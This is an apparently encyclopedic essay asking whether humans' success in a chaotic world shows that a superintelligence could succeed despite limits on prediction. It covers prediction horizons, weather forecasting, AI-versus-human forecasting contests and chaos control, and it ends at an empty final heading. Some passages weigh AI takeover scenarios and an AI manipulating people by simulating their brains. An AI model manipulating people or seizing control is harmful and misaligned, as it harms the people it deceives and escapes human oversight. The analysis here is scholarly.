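# Human dominance over other species as evidence that intelligence can succeed in an unpredictable world

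## The argument, and what chaos does to prediction

The argument from human dominance is about how much intelligence can achieve in a world nobody can predict in detail. Humans have never been able to forecast the weather or the movements of herds far ahead, yet they spread over nearly all the land on Earth and had a large effect on many other species. Some writers on artificial intelligence take this history as evidence about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though still bound by physical law. They reason that if humans achieved this much without long-range forecasts, a more capable agent could achieve more without them.

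The argument from human dominance is a reply to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, which Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature at one instant and could compute the whole future from them. In such a world, more intelligence would always bring more foresight. Heninger and Johnson object that many systems are chaotic, so reliable predictions are possible only a short time ahead, however intelligent the predictor is, and that intelligence is much less useful without predictions to plan on.

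*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, responds that reasoning of this kind proves too much. In the post's simplified version, chaos is common and planning needs prediction, so planning can only go so far, and superintelligence is therefore impossible. The same reasoning would show that humans are impossible. Heninger and Johnson never claimed anything that strong, and they say explicitly that chaos does not make intelligence useless. The objection therefore refutes the simplified version but only raises some doubt about their argument.

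In full, the argument from human dominance runs as follows:

1. The natural world is full of chaotic processes, the weather among them.
2. Humans cannot forecast those processes far ahead.
3. Humans came to dominate other species anyway. (Disputed: writers disagree about what "dominate" means and about what caused it.)
4. So large-scale control of one's surroundings does not require long forecasts.
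5. So limits on forecasting do not by themselves cap what a more intelligent agent could achieve. (Disputed: the human case may not carry over to AI.)

A species is ecologically dominant if it has a large effect on the range, numbers and survival of other species, even if it doesn't intentionally control them. If dominance is taken to require intentional control, the claim that humans dominate other species is weaker.

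The list also omits why humans succeeded, which the conclusion depends on. Their success is evidence about intelligence if they prevailed because they reason better than other animals. But they may have prevailed because they inherited tools and habits from thousands of earlier generations, or because there were so many of them, and a single clever machine might lack those advantages. Extending the argument to AI has a further weakness, since a superintelligence would have humans as rivals, while early humans competed with other animals. If the argument works, it can remove the objection that the world is too unpredictable for intelligence to succeed, but a superintelligence might still face limits unrelated to forecasting.

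### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaos is behaviour in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so detailed forecasts fail after a finite time. This can happen without any randomness. Two copies of a system that start almost alike can follow the same deterministic laws and still end up as different as two copies picked at random. A forecaster always starts with some error, because instruments have finite precision, computers round their numbers, and heat and quantum effects disturb matter at the smallest scales. A detailed forecast is useful only while that error stays small.

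The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run average. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics, give the standard estimate:

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here t is the horizon, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is the error in the forecaster's knowledge of the starting state. Δ is the largest error the forecaster will tolerate. If Δ is set to the size of the system's ordinary swings, t is the point at which the long-run average does as well as the forecast. λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow. After a time t the error has grown to δe^(λt), and the forecast fails when it reaches Δ. Solving for t gives the formula.

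Because the prediction horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error, each halving of that error adds the same amount of time, ln 2/λ. Adding twenty such intervals therefore requires measurements about a million times more accurate. Heninger and Johnson likewise write that better measurement brings only logarithmic returns. In practice, the horizon depends almost entirely on λ.

The inverse of λ is the Lyapunov time, over which an error grows about 2.7-fold. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) reports a convention that meaningful prediction is impossible past two or three Lyapunov times, which assumes that the starting error is between a seventh and a twentieth of the tolerable one. Lyapunov times vary enormously. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that they are typically less than a second for chaos in neurons and probably more than 100,000 years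 for convection in the Earth's mantle, so chaos in the mantle doesn't limit any forecast that people would want. The same page treats weather and solar storms as chaotic, and food webs and markets as likely to be chaotic, though this is hard to prove. Erratic changes in a food web's animal populations, for example, may come from chaos among the species or from the effects of weather. The strongest support for the claim that nature is full of chaotic processes therefore comes from moving fluids.

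AI Impacts calculates how an error grows in a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction among three discs at the corners of a triangle. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between discs is 5 cm. Suppose the shot is off to one side by a tiny distance b. Because the disc is curved, the angle at which the ball hits it changes by at least b/R. Reflection doubles that difference to at least 2b/R, so by the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, it is at least 2bL/R away from its intended path. With these sizes 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

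After 12 bounces, an error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball on course for the centre of the next disc may miss it.

The general formula gives the same answer. With time counted in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.61. If the tolerable error is 2 cm and the starting error is an atom's width, the prediction horizon is 11.9 bounces. With a launcher accurate to a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, it is between seven and eight. Making the launcher a thousand times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, adds only about four bounces (ln 1000/ln 5 ≈ 4.3). Heisenberg's uncertainty principle then prevents further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence with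 better cameras and machining might predict better than people after eight bounces but would face the same limit. Skilled players still score well by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board.

### The horizon for weather

The formula is an idealisation that holds strictly only for vanishingly small errors over very long times. In real systems, the rate at which errors grow varies with the starting state. The formula also implies that a forecaster could predict any distance ahead by measuring precisely enough. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains why this may not be true of the atmosphere.

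The meteorologist Edward Lorenz noted that errors in forecasting a cyclone double in about three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Suppose a computer model forecasts cyclones accurately for seven days, and a bigger computer then halves the spacing of its grid. The finer detail adds errors that double twice as fast, so the forecast gains only half of seven days. The next halving gains a quarter of seven days, and the total approaches (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) × 7 = 14 days. On this account, the forecast horizon stays finite however small the first error is. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow behave this way.

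Forecasts within the two-week range keep improving. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing machine-learning forecasts in 2025, and its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* puts their errors 5 to 15 percent below those of ECMWF's physics-based model for most variables, out to 15 days. For rainfall, the improvement is equivalent to up to one extra day of forecast range.

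Researchers still disagree about how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes an estimate by Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth of 129 days, give or take seven. They reason that sunlight carries quantum noise into the atmosphere, and that no trace of the starting state can survive once incoming sunlight has replaced all the atmosphere's energy. Their estimate is an upper bound, so the true limit could be far lower.

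Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week figure with an experiment. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared the run with the weather that followed, and traced the error back through the network to find how to adjust the starting state. They repeated this many times for each of 732 start times in 2020, which reduced the average error at ten days by 86 percent. For 61 of those start times, they then adjusted the starting state using 32 days of recorded weather. The resulting forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful to day 27.5 and kept some measurable skill to day 33.

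The procedure needs the later weather as an input, so it shows that very good starting states exist but gives a forecaster no way to find one in time. Part of the gain also comes from cancelling GraphCast's own faults: at four days, the adjusted states cut its error by 62 percent but cut the error of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 percent. Palmer gives another reason for caution, which is that Pangu-Weather completely failed in one test to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors. Still, Vonich and Hakim scored their runs against the real atmosphere, and their result is hard to explain if there is a strict two-week limit.

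The dispute hardly matters for the argument from human dominance, because all three figures (14, 33 and 129 days) are well short of a year, and people settled the continents over tens of thousands of years.

More importantly, statistics are often predictable where particular outcomes are not. Nobody can tell whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon next March, but anyone with the city's records can say how often it rains there in March. The first is a question about weather and the second about climate, and some forecasts fall in between. In *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) look three and four weeks ahead, where single-outcome forecasts have mostly failed. They divide the historical record for each place into five equally common bands and estimate the chance that the target week will fall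 into each. The benchmark is climatology, which gives each band its historical one-in-five chance.

Their method learns the systematic errors in a model's past forecasts and corrects the new ones. In a live contest that ECMWF ran in autumn 2025, their entry came first for temperature, rainfall and pressure at both ranges. On rainfall, the models of all six government forecasting centres in the contest did worse than climatology. So forecasts of averages and odds can still have some skill past two weeks, but that skill is hard to achieve.

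Heninger and Johnson point out that statistical prediction can also fail, because in some chaotic systems the long-run pattern shifts unpredictably or depends on how the system started. When the pattern holds, it is often all a planner needs. Someone sewing winter clothing needs to know that winters are cold, not what the temperature will be on a particular day. Human dominance is therefore an example of success without long-range forecasts of particular events, though not of success without any prediction.

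### The human record

According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), tropical foragers left Africa for southwest Asia between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. Their descendants reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the latitude of Moscow by 40,000 and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000. By 13,000 years ago people had come almost to the southern tip of South America, and by 5,000 years ago they occupied virtually every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands in Oceania, a wider range than that of any other land vertebrate. On the steppe of northern Eurasia they faced months at −20 °C, high winds and unfamiliar prey, and they needed tailored clothing, solid shelters and new ways of making heat and light. Local genetic change played only a small part in this spread, according to Boyd and colleagues, so people adapted to each new habitat mainly by using what they had learned.

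How much this supports the argument depends on how far chaos limits intelligence and on what made humans so successful, both of which are disputed. Heninger and Johnson hold that chaos limits skill in ways no intelligence can overcome. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that people not only forecast the weather but also find ways to handle whatever weather comes. The psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker attribute human success to reasoning about cause and effect within a single lifetime (the cognitive niche). Boyd and colleagues attribute it to inheriting and gradually improving what others learned (the cultural niche). Other explanations include large, connected populations, or time and a steadier climate.

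## The view that unpredictability caps what intelligence can gain

### Low ceilings

Heninger and Johnson challenge the assumption that intelligence can rise so far above the human level that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. They consider a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory, constrained only by the laws of physics, so any limit they find also applies to weaker systems. They focus on prediction, where a superintelligence should have an unusually large advantage, because a limit there would be more surprising than a limit on a skill that needs dexterity.

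A task can leave little headroom for more intelligence because it is too easy or because it is too hard. AI Impacts illustrates this with games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, and no intelligence can do better. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot once the ball has bounced more than a few times. Chess lies in between. Computers have beaten the best humans since 1997, so human players were not near the limit. Heninger and Johnson hold that chaos leaves little headroom in some important skills, as it does in pinball.

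Persuasion may be one area where unpredictability limits what intelligence can gain. A superintelligence might manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing many messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked. If the brain activity that matters is chaotic, the simulation will diverge from the person within about a second. AI Impacts expects that the machine would then have to rely on rules of thumb about how people behave, as human persuaders do, and that the ceiling on persuasion may be fairly low. It has not checked this against the record of human brainwashing. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post objects that ordinary manipulators succeed without simulating anyone. Even if chaos rules out simulation, it remains unclear how well other methods of persuasion could work.

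Heninger and Johnson qualify their claim by saying that many tasks undoubtedly still have ample room for improvement, and that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed. AI Impacts adds that some chaotic systems stay partly controllable. For example, people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, though a controller would have to adjust the inputs daily as new uncertainties grew.

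How far chaos reduces the value of intelligence depends on how many worthwhile goals require the details it makes unpredictable, and proving that a system is chaotic doesn't show how many do. Another commenter on the post complains that the post merges two claims, that a superintelligence would not be omniscient and that it would have little room to outperform humans. The commenter imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually able people, each running at 100 times human speed and working together through robot bodies. This AI still could not forecast a chaotic system indefinitely, but it would be far more capable than humanity is now.

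### Whether long-term work rewards intelligence

Even without a hard ceiling, each increase in intelligence might add less skill than the last. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that this happens as plans reach further ahead. They say forecasting errors grow with the time horizon until a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite Philip Tetlock, a researcher on forecasting, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are very easy or hopelessly hard and work on those in between, where effort helps most. They claim that small differences can have large effects in economies and countries, but not that these systems meet the mathematical definition of chaos.

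Barak and Edelman use this view to judge whether AI could take control from humans. They accept that someone may build an AI that can plan over years, but its opponents would be people equipped with AI tools for shorter jobs, such as writing software, whose results anyone can check when the work is done. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. If greater intelligence improves long-range strategy only a little, the first firm gains very little from having an AI as chief executive.

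Barak and Edelman's evidence is cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests, grouped by occupation. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, economists 1.0, and lawyers and judges 0.9. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. These chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors, so their firms evidently valued them highly. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers, about three standard deviations above the average.

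The data fit other explanations. AI Impacts notes that the same pattern would appear if intelligence trades off against something else chief executives need, such as charisma. The division of jobs into short-term and long-term is also doubtful. A reader of the essay notes that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture when its usefulness was not at all obvious, and Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof. Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.6 and then 0.85. Barak and Edelman count decisions that affect more people as longer-range, so on their theory larger firms should need intelligence less. Larger firms may attract more able applicants, but then the scores are weak evidence of what the work requires.

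AI Impacts also revises the theory. As the horizon lengthens, each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit, but the skill needed for the best possible performance need not fall, because good rules of thumb for a chaotic setting are hard to find. AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are perfectly predictable and intelligence gives some advantage even amid chaos. On this view, chaos makes the gap between them smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

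Barak and Edelman give a separate reason, based on how machines learn, to expect trouble with long horizons. Suppose a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. Its chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. If p is 5 percent, that chance is 60 percent for ten steps but only 0.6 percent for a hundred. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try again any number of times, which is impossible in the real world. This is a serious obstacle to learning long strategies by trial and error, though a system that could learn from records of other people's attempts would need fewer trials of its own.

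### Exponential knowledge, linear foresight

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), an AI conference paper, applies the mathematics of the prediction horizon to superintelligence in general. It defines a more intelligent agent as one better at predicting the future and choosing actions that serve its goals. Some futurists expect machine intelligence to grow exponentially, but the horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so exponential growth in knowledge may extend it only linearly.

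The paper demonstrates this with a simple chaotic rule, in which each value is the square of the previous one minus 1.9:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁² − 1.9

Suppose x is an object's position in metres, starting at 0.5, and each step takes one second. If the starting position is mismeasured by one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ m), the forecast is off by more than 50 percent after 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more accurately delays an error that large only until 74 seconds.

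The horizon formula, t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), accounts for these figures. A gain of 25 steps from a millionfold improvement implies that λ is ln(10⁶)/25, or about 0.55 per step. In the paper, the smallest measurable distance is the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ m. By the formula, improving precision from an ångström to the Planck length, a factor of about 10²⁵, would add about 104 steps. The horizon would then be 153 seconds, or 3.1 times as long, compared with 3.14 times in the paper's simulation. In a simulation of three bodies moving under gravity, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by 5.6, from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

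The paper also looks for diminishing returns in chess, where there is no chaos. Stockfish, a chess program, chose moves in 100 half-finished games while examining different numbers of positions. The paper compares those choices with the three best moves from a search of 2³⁴ positions, which took about four hours. Stockfish was just as likely to find one of those three moves after examining 2²³ positions as after examining 2³⁰, which is 128 times as many. Beyond about 2¹⁹ positions, each doubling of the search changed its choice only 5 percent of the time.

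The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning, but these experiments support a narrower conclusion. The simulations vary only the accuracy of the measurement and take the governing equation as known, whereas much of what intelligence contributes is finding that equation. The chess test likewise varies only the amount of searching. AlphaZero, a program that learned to judge positions by playing against itself, had already beaten Stockfish decisively. The paper acknowledges this but argues that neural networks also stop improving after a certain amount of training.

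The paper concedes that small advantages can decide contests. A player who finds a better move 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 percent of games. A machine that predicts share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading. So even if extra intelligence adds only a little foresight, it may still give a large advantage over competitors.

### Whether humans have used up the regularities

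A more careful version of the pessimistic view avoids the objection that it would rule out human success too. In this version, the world contains a limited number of regularities that a planner can exploit, such as the seasons, the habits of animals and the laws of chemistry, and humans have already found most of them. What remains is noise, so a more intelligent agent would have little left to discover.

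Nobody has shown that unpredictability caps what intelligence can gain, and showing it would be hard. The argument would have to allow for continued human progress, which most people expect to be considerable. If human scientists still have much to discover, so does a superintelligence, which might discover it sooner. The argument would also have to rule out every way of working around a chaotic system or changing it to make it predictable. Without such an argument, we can only guess how much regularity remains undiscovered, and we have no particular reason to guess that it is close to zero.

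Machine-learning models now forecast the weather with smaller errors than competing physics-based models. This is some evidence that even a chaotic system that scientists have studied intensively has regularities left to find. But the improvement is modest, which fits a weaker form of the pessimistic view, in which plenty remains to be found but each discovery is harder than the last.

### Forecasting as a test

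Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned the pessimistic view into a testable prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that some tasks have a high irreducible error, which no forecaster can avoid because the events themselves are partly random. They proposed that humans are already near this limit in forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans there, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They acknowledged that they had not settled how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

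Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared teams of professional forecasters with teams of AI systems, or bots, since 2024. In spring 2026, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events to be decided between January and May. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in each season. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

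| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction when the professionals were far ahead of the bots. By summer 2026, ten professionals led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The best individual humans kept a clearer lead. When Wilson ranked each person and bot individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

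Bots did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won the cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and humans came third and fourth among hundreds of entrants. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written while the contest was still running, cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, but changed that view partly because the models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.

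A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, reporting that language models have not equalled superforecasters in Good Judgment's own client work, though it calls its sample small. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients.

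The results don't yet refute the prediction, because no AI team has meaningfully outperformed a team of trained humans in a direct contest. But they give much less support to the reason behind it, that humans are near the irreducible error.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the difference clear. It is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that q is the probability of the event given everything anyone could know in advance, and p is the forecaster's estimate. The expected score is then

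q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If q is 0.7, nobody can expect to do better than 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 and another who says 0.8 will both average 0.22, so they tie although both could improve. Metaculus uses a different scoring rule, but the error divides into the same two parts. A tie between humans and machines therefore shows that their own errors affect their scores about equally, but not how large those errors are.

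An improving system would also tie with humans as it passed their level. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. They gained about one more by summer, too small a change to distinguish from chance, so the scores fit either a plateau or continued slow improvement. Several more seasons of ties would be real evidence of a ceiling if the underlying models kept getting better during that time.

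In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander discusses a 2010 study, coauthored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on sports and 6 percent on box office revenue. Reeves infers that most of the remaining error may be irreducible. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep their games unpredictable, for instance by evening out the teams. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professionals improve on a naive guess by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the markets on sports.

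Alexander also compares forecasters on a rough scale where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Professional superforecasters score about 35, and the world's best team, under ideal conditions, scores between 40 and 50. If those figures are roughly right, typical superforecasters have not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, because the best team has already done better. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans, but the estimates behind that figure are partly guesswork.

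Human forecasters also differ widely in how far ahead they can predict. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. If world events followed the horizon formula, with the same λ and Δ for everyone, a fivefold longer horizon would require raising Δ/δ to the fifth power. The regular forecasters were probably limited by skill rather than chaos, because they failed to use information that was available to them.

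None of this tests Barak and Edelman's claim about strategies that run for years, because the Metaculus questions are settled within months. The contests also do not directly measure the kind of prediction a planner needs, which is what will happen if they take a certain action. Most contest questions ask only whether an event will occur. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions and were preparing an experiment to measure the gap.

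## The reply from the human case: control by correction instead of forecasting

The LessWrong post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the simplified argument from chaos would also rule out human success. Humans did succeed, so the argument must contain a mistake, most likely the premise that planning needs prediction. A planner does need some predictions, but the argument only works if it must predict as far ahead as its goal.

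The objection does not refute the claim that particular tasks have low ceilings, because humans fail at those tasks too. Someone could also accept everything that human abilities have achieved in a chaotic world and still expect intelligence above the human level to add little. One reply is that a sceptic watching the ancestors of humans could have expected equally little from the step up to humans, and would have been wrong. But that is a single precedent, and it supports the reply only if intelligence explains why humans achieved more than their ancestors.

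### Why correction needs less foresight

An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance and carried out without looking at the results. Feedback control means repeatedly acting, observing the result and correcting errors before they grow. The pinball calculation assumes an open-loop plan, since the player launches the ball and then only watches.

Suppose instead that the player can push the ball between bounces, perhaps with a magnet under the board. Let x(k) be the ball's distance from its intended path at bounce k, and u(k) the distance by which the push shifts it before the next bounce. Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so

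x(k+1) = 5x(k) + u(k)

Without pushes, u is always zero, and an atom-sized error grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces, as before.

Now let the player measure the error at every bounce with a crude instrument that may be wrong by up to 1 mm. The reading is x(k) + e, where e is the instrument's error, and the player sets the push to −5 times the reading. The next error is then

x(k+1) = 5x(k) − 5(x(k) + e) = −5e

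The old error has cancelled out, leaving only the latest measurement error multiplied by five, so the ball stays within 5 mm of its path whether it has bounced twice or a thousand times. The instrument is ten million times coarser than the atom-scale precision needed to forecast 12 bounces.

The player still has to predict, but only one bounce ahead. They need to know roughly how fast errors grow and how far a push moves the ball, and their estimates can be quite wrong. A player who thinks the growth factor is 4.5 will push too weakly every time, but the error will never exceed 9 mm. Any estimate between 4 and 6 keeps the error bounded. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post insists that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it, but in this example that is true only of the interval between corrections.

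Nobody could list the player's pushes in advance, because they depend on measurement errors that haven't happened yet, but anyone can predict that the ball will be within 5 mm of its path. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a similar example from chess. A person playing against the program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

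### Speed, precision and force

The essayist Gwern argues in a comment on the pinball essay that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts very fast can manage with poor predictions and weak pushes. One of Gwern's examples is the plasma in a fusion reactor. It is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place.

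The pinball equation shows how steep the exchange is between speed and precision. If the player corrects only once every n bounces, the error can reach 5ⁿ times the measurement error before the next correction. To keep the ball within 5 mm of its path, the player therefore needs these instruments:

| Bounces between corrections | Largest tolerable measurement error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm |
| 2 | 0.2 mm |
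| 3 | 0.04 mm |
| 6 | 0.0003 mm |
| 12 | 0.00000002 mm (a fifth of an atom's width) |

A player who corrects only every 12 bounces is in almost the same position as the forecaster. Correcting twice as often helps far more than any plausible improvement in instruments.

The strength of the push also matters. If the strongest available push moves the ball 1 cm, the player can never recover from an error above 2.5 mm, however good the measurements, because the next bounce would add more than 1 cm to the error. A weak controller therefore has to correct errors while they are small, which takes better measurements or faster reactions.

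### How much information control takes

Control theorists have worked out the minimum information a controller needs. Suppose the player knows only that the error lies in an interval of width w. One bounce stretches the interval to 5w. A message of R bits can identify which of 2ᴿ equal parts contains the error, which reduces the uncertainty to 5w/2ᴿ. With two bits per bounce, the uncertainty grows by a quarter each time, while with three bits it shrinks by three-eighths each time until new disturbances balance the shrinkage. Stabilising the ball takes more than log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce on average.

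This is the simplest case of the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general form for linear systems without noise. In such a system, small errors grow or shrink by a fixed factor in each direction, and the minimum capacity is the sum of the logarithms of the factors larger than one. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that a noisy channel must also have a capacity of at least the logarithm of the growth factor. According to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), the critical rate depends only on the product of the growth factors, so it doesn't matter how long the controller must keep the system steady.

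A forecaster needs the same 2.3 bits for every bounce, but needs all of them before the launch. For 12 bounces that is about 28 bits, equivalent to knowing the starting position to an atom's width. The controller needs just as many bits in total, but it gets them a few at a time from errors that have already grown large enough to measure, so it never has to measure anything very small.

The theorem covers idealised systems. In real ones, the growth factor itself may vary unpredictably, and messages may be lost. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a controller can sometimes stabilise a system using a finite number of bits per step even when the growth factor has no upper limit. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (2012) derives limits on the data rate and the share of lost messages, both of which become stricter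 as the system becomes more unstable.

### Controlling chaos with small pushes

The pinball example assumes a player strong enough to cancel every error, but chaotic systems can often be controlled with small pushes. Dubé and Després (1999), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, recount how physicists came to accept this. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann summed up his hopes for science: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." In lectures in 1985 the physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake, arguing that small pushes on a chaotic system lead only to other chaotic motions, so such a system is generally neither predictable nor controllable. Most physicists thought the same until 1990.

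That year Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, published a method that works with small pushes. They started from the fact that a chaotic system typically contains an infinite number of cycles that it could repeat forever if it were ever exactly on one. The cycles are unstable, so the slightest error carries the system away, but as it wanders it keeps coming back near them. The method takes four steps:

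1. Record the system's state once per cycle and look for states to which it nearly returns. Choose the cycle that gives the most useful behaviour.
2. Measure how errors grow or shrink around that cycle, and how the cycle moves when some adjustable setting changes.
3. Wait until the system wanders close to the chosen cycle.
4. Change the setting slightly, so that at the next pass the system lands on the line along which errors shrink. It then approaches the cycle by itself. Repeat whenever it strays.

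The controller doesn't need the system's equations, because it can get everything in the first two steps by observation.

The chaotic rule from the previous section, in which each value is the square of the one before minus 1.9, shows the arithmetic in one dimension. The value −0.9663 reproduces itself, so it is a cycle of length one. Close to it, each step multiplies a small error by −1.93, which means the error nearly doubles and changes sign. Dubé and Després give the correction for a system with one variable:

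δp = −(U/V) δx

Here δx is the present error, U is the factor by which it grows, V is the effect of the setting on the next value, and δp is the change to make to the setting. If the adjustable setting is the constant 1.9, then U is −1.93 and V is −1. Suppose the system wanders to −0.9563, an error of 0.01. Without a correction, the error would be 0.019 at the next step and larger after that. If the controller lowers the constant from 1.9 to 1.8807 for one step, the next value is −0.9662 and the error falls to about 0.0001. Changing the constant by 1 percent has stopped the chaos, and later changes will be smaller.

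Ott and colleagues pointed out that chaos can be an advantage for control. If a system has a single stable cycle, small changes can shift that cycle only slightly, so big improvements require big alterations. A chaotic system has many cycles, and the controller can switch between them without rebuilding the system.

Experiments soon confirmed the method. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists successes with a magnetically driven ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth--Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies chaos control to keeping a spacecraft near one of the points where it can travel in step with the Earth and the Moon. It also describes open-loop alternatives, in which the operator shakes the system in a fixed rhythm or at random. These can also replace chaos with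 a regular cycle, but the operator can't choose which cycle.

Smaller corrections mean a longer wait. In the 1990 paper, the average wait before the system comes close enough to the target grows as a power of 1/p, where p is the largest permitted change to the setting. The exponent is about 1.2 in the paper's numerical example, so halving the permitted change slightly more than doubles the wait. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) shortened the wait for systems that behave roughly as if they had one variable. They used the system's sensitivity to steer it quickly to the target, even with noise.

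So Dyson was wrong about chaotic systems in general. His doubts still have some force for systems such as the atmosphere, which has far more variables than a laser or a ribbon. In such systems, applying the corrections may be harder than getting enough data. If errors doubled daily in each of a thousand independent directions, the data-rate theorem would require only a thousand bits a day, but the controller would also need a way to correct errors in all thousand directions. The method also achieves less than most planners want, since it can only select behaviour that the system nearly produces anyway.

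### What long forecasts are worth to someone who can adapt

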